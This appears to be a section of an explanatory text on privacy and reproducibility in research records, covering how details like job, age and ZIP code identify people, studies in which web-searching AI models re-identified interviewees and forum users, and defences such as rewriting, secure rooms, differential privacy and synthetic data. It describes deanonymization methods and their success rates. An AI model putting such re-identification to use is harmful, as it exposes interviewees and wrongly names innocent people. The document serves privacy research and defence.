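About 340 million people live in the United States. If 1 in 160 is a man of 47, and 1 in 2,000 of those men is a veterinarian, about 1,060 people fit. A search among the dead starts from a much smaller group, since about 3 million Americans die each year. If 1 in 400 of them is a man of 47, the same job narrows the group to about four, and the drowned brother almost certainly identifies the man. Real details are not independent, since veterinarians are more common in farming counties, but these rough figures show why a job and an age can be enough to identify someone who has died.

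Even ordinary facts can identify people when combined. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that the combination of ZIP code, birth date and gender is unique for 87% of Americans. Two genders, 365 birthdays and about 80 birth years give 58,400 possible combinations. If the residents of a ZIP code with 10,000 people were spread evenly among them, about 84% would share theirs with nobody else, which is close to Sweeney's figure. Many obituaries print the birth date and the town.

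### Identifying people from interviews

Interviewees are alive and usually agreed to take part. In December 2025, Anthropic published the transcripts of its 1,250 pilot interviews with professionals, after redacting some details. A month later, Li (2026) reported in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* that AI models with web search could link some of the interviews to published research.

Li started with the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned a specific publication. For six of the 24, the model found the publication, and Li confirmed each match by comparing the details. Some of these publications were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee. A paper with several authors narrows the search to a few people. The six matches are a quarter of the interviews Li attempted but about 5% of all the interviews with scientists. Each attempt cost less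 than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

The consequences could be serious. Some interviewees had admitted to doubts about their technical skills, criticised colleagues, or described uses of AI that their employers or journals might not allow. The colleagues had not given any consent. Li also noted that the risk grows over time because a project that was unpublished during the interview may appear in a journal a year later.

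Li told Anthropic about the results the day after the release and suggested that it withdraw the transcripts, at least temporarily, and ask participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of the raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic then clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by January 8, 2026.

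Anthropic's reply is a fair answer to the charge that it published the interviews without permission, but it is weaker on anonymity. The interviewer told participants from the general workforce that their answers "won't be personally attributed" to them, which many people would take to mean that nobody could find out who they were. The advice was also hard to follow, because few people could have predicted which combination of details would identify them. In several cases, no single answer identified the scientist, but the scientist gave more details in response to follow-up questions until the project was recognisable.

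Larger tests followed within months. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 33 of the same scientists and judged that their system had correctly identified nine. It named two others wrongly and gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers had no list of true identities to check against, so they are uncertain about the real rate. They had firmer evidence for 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles. After they removed the links and other direct identifiers, the system identified 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. People who advertise their real names are probably easier to find than people who hide them.

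Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, selected 40 search histories from a set that the internet company AOL released in 2006. They chose histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and left out people who had searched for their own names. A model identified 10 of the people. Because the researchers picked promising cases, this result doesn't show what share of all AOL users could be identified. In a separate test with artificial records, one model named the right person in 16 of 20 cases when asked only for an ordinary analysis. A researcher who gives records to a model with web access could therefore learn somebody's identity without trying to.

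*AgentDoxx* reports the widest search of Anthropic's pilot interviews, covering all 1,250 and finding 43 verified matches (3.4%). This share is a minimum, since an interview without a verified match may still be identifiable. To measure the risk where the correct identities were known, the researchers also created 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people. The best models identified nearly half of these people, but all of them had described themselves online, so the figure doesn't apply to the general public.

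Wrong identifications cause a different harm. When the right person appeared in the search results but the model chose somebody else, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time. That person may then have to deny statements from an interview they never gave.

Because these searches are inexpensive, they also affect whether records count as anonymous under the law. Under the GDPR, data are anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the person, taking into account cost, time and available technology. A transcript that passed this test in 2018 might fail it now. The American research rule similarly depends on whether a researcher can "readily" identify somebody, and it requires federal agencies to re-examine what counts as identifiable information at least every four years.

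### How well rewriting protects people

The usual defence is a program that finds and masks names, places and dates. *AgentDoxx* applied one to 143 of the artificial interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person. After masking, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Masking leaves phrases that describe one person without naming them, such as "I ran the only night clinic in the valley for eleven years".

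Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested stronger methods on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews. They had chosen these because a model could link each one to a person or a small set of people, which is partly why their number is higher than 43. Their own method, AURA, first has a model with web search look for the details that make a particular interview risky. Another model rewrites only those passages, for instance by turning the night clinic into "a rural health service". The program then keeps the version that reveals least. Three models tried to identify the people after each treatment:

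| Treatment | Interviews still identified, out of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names, places and dates | 26–40 | 96% |
| Asking a model once to anonymise the text | 11–18 | 87% |
| An earlier method of repeated rewriting | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72–76% |

AURA clearly did best on privacy, and it kept more content than the earlier rewriting method. But it can't guarantee privacy, because a later model might identify people whom these three could not, and nobody can take back a published transcript.

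The lost content is a particular problem for anyone checking a pattern. Li and colleagues measured content in pairs, each joining a fact about the interviewee to something they said about AI. After AURA rewrote the interviews, 96% to 98% of the statements about AI were still recoverable, and the losses were mainly in the facts about the speakers. An outsider could therefore check how many people worried about unreliable AI, but would have more trouble checking whether nurses worried more than lawyers, because the rewritten interviews would describe some nurses as "healthcare workers". Rewriting can also create differential error if it blurs unusual jobs more than common ones.

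All these tests concern living people, many of them professionals with publications or websites. There appears to be no published test on death reports, which could be easier or harder to match to a person. They are shorter than interviews, and many people who die leave little trace online. But an obituary gives a searcher a named summary of the person's life, often with the date of death. The organisations that hold the reports could measure the risk without exposing anyone. Staff who already know the identities could try to match a random sample to obituaries on a closed computer, then publish only the success rate.

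### Checking patterns in records that nobody can publish

Anthropic's pilot transcripts show a conflict between privacy and reliability. Because the company published them, outsiders could read the interviewer's questions and recode the answers, but they could also identify some of the participants. For the later study of Claude users, Anthropic published only selected quotes, which protects participants better but leaves readers dependent on the company's own coding.

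The obituary study has the same weakness, because the agreement with Legacy.com keeps the collection closed even though the texts have already appeared in public. The violent-death narratives are more sensitive but easier to check, because researchers can apply to the CDC for access. Mezuk and colleagues did so and found that narratives were missing more often for some groups than for others. Reliability depends on access for some independent researchers, which doesn't require opening the records to everyone.

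There are several ways to protect records while allowing some checks:

| Method | What it protects against | Checks it allows | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Public exposure, if users keep their promises | Almost any, by approved researchers | Critics without an institution, or without months to wait, can't take part |
| Secure analysis room | Copying and leaks | Any that the tools in the room can run | Some models are too large or run only on a company's servers |
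| Minimum group sizes | Singling out people in published tables | Totals and comparisons of large groups | Small groups disappear |
| Differential privacy | Learning much about any one record from published results | Large counts, up to a limit | Small groups disappear in noise |
| Synthetic records | Direct sight of the real records | Testing code, and patterns that the generator copied | Rare cases and unexpected patterns |

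Restricted access relies on trust. A researcher signs an agreement not to identify anyone, then receives the files. This allows close reading, hand-coding and every other check in the earlier sections. But files can leak, and a researcher who passes them to a chatbot with web search may break the agreement by accident.

Files never leave a secure analysis room, which may be a physical room or a remote connection. Researchers bring their questions and code, and staff inspect the results before releasing them. This is safer, but checking a study may require the same model it used, or a better one, and the room must be able to run it. Models without web access are a sensible choice here, although three such models in *AgentDoxx* identified 15% to 28% of the artificial interviews from memory alone. Staff should therefore read any text a model produces before releasing it.

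Minimum group sizes apply to published tables. The agreement for the violent-death data requires researchers to hide any count below five. Hiding one number isn't always enough. If a table gives a total of 20 deaths and shows groups of 9 and 8, anyone can work out that the hidden group has 3. Counts above the minimum can also reveal private information. If a table shows that all six dentists who died in a county had a history of addiction, a reader who knew one of them learns about his addiction.

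The rule against publishing small counts can also hide the evidence needed to test for bias. American Indian and Alaska Native people had the highest odds of lacking a coroner's narrative, but only 267 of them lacked one in data covering 37 states and other jurisdictions plus Puerto Rico over as many as 15 years, an average of about seven per place. Most cells in a table by state and year would be hidden, so an outsider could not tell whether a few offices were responsible for the whole gap.

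### Differential privacy and synthetic records

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one record. The analyst adds random noise so that, for every possible result:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, including a particular person's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. This limit holds whatever else an attacker knows, including everything in published obituaries.

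For a simple count, the usual method draws the noise from a distribution whose spread is proportional to 1/ε. With ε at 0.1, the noise is within ±30 about 95% of the time. A true count of 2,000 deaths would usually appear as a number between 1,970 and 2,030, which hardly matters, but a true count of 12 could appear as 40 or as a negative number. A researcher could still compare men with women across the country, but could not study suicides among vets in one state.

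Each further question weakens the protection. In the simplest accounting, 50 questions at an ε of 0.1 each add up to an ε of 5, which allows a result to be up to 148 times as likely with a record as without it. The organisation holding the data therefore has to limit the total number of questions. This limit makes findings harder to check, because a careful critic wants to try several definitions of the same theme.

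If differential privacy is applied to one record at a time, a woman who appears in the obituaries of her husband, father and sister has weaker protection than somebody who appears in only one, because the limit on her privacy loss is 3ε instead of ε. To protect her as strongly, the analyst would have to treat all the records that mention her as a single record, and would first have to work out which records those are.

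Differential privacy works much less well on text than on counts. Li and colleagues also tested a program that rewrites each word with differential privacy. At its strictest setting, the three models identified nobody, but none of the content survived. At its loosest, 59% of the content survived and the models identified between 4 and 10 of the 53 people, which is worse than AURA on both measures. The program's guarantee applies to single words, so its ε values aren't comparable with the ε for a count of deaths.

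Synthetic records are artificial records generated by a model to resemble the real collection. Outsiders can use them freely to write and debug code, then send the code to the organisation to run on the real records. This saves them a lot of time working in a secure room. Synthetic records are much weaker as evidence, because they contain only the patterns that the generator learned, plus any it introduced. For example, if the generator tends to describe women as caring, the synthetic obituaries will too.

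Synthetic records are also unsuitable for some of the most useful checks, such as looking for a stock sentence behind the "plant tree" theme. A generator that paraphrases would hide the repetition, while one that copies sentences exactly might also copy something private. Synthetic records can also reveal the identities of real people. Human judges could not tell the artificial interviews in *AgentDoxx* from real ones, yet models identified nearly half of the people they were based on. That was the purpose of the test, and the researchers have not released the interviews, but a careless generator that works from one person's facts at a time could produce the same result by accident.

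### Matching the protection to the check

Many doubts about a pattern can be checked without access to whole texts. For the obituaries, Markowitz's team could ask Legacy.com for permission to publish monthly counts of each dictionary word, and of phrases such as "funeral service", for each large newspaper, along with the number of obituaries and their average length. The counts would show whether "service" drives the tradition score and whether the fall in benevolence follows changes in the sources. With small counts removed, they would reveal almost nothing about any family.

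For interviews, a company could publish rewritten transcripts and keep the originals in a secure room. Outsiders could use the public version to see whether a theme makes sense, then apply for access to the originals to check differences between groups. Participants should hear before the interview that somebody may be able to identify them even without their names. They should also have a chance to read the transcript afterwards and remove passages, since they can't know at the start what they will reveal when answering follow-up questions.

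Checking death reports requires the originals more often, because the main doubts are about what the abstractors wrote and what the model inferred from it. An independent team could draw a random sample in a secure room, code it without seeing the model's scores, and publish only the error rates. For a small group, even those rates may be too revealing or too uncertain to publish by state. The team could combine several years or states, but should first check that record-keeping was consistent across them. If it wasn't, the combined figure may be wrong for the group even if it is safe to publish.
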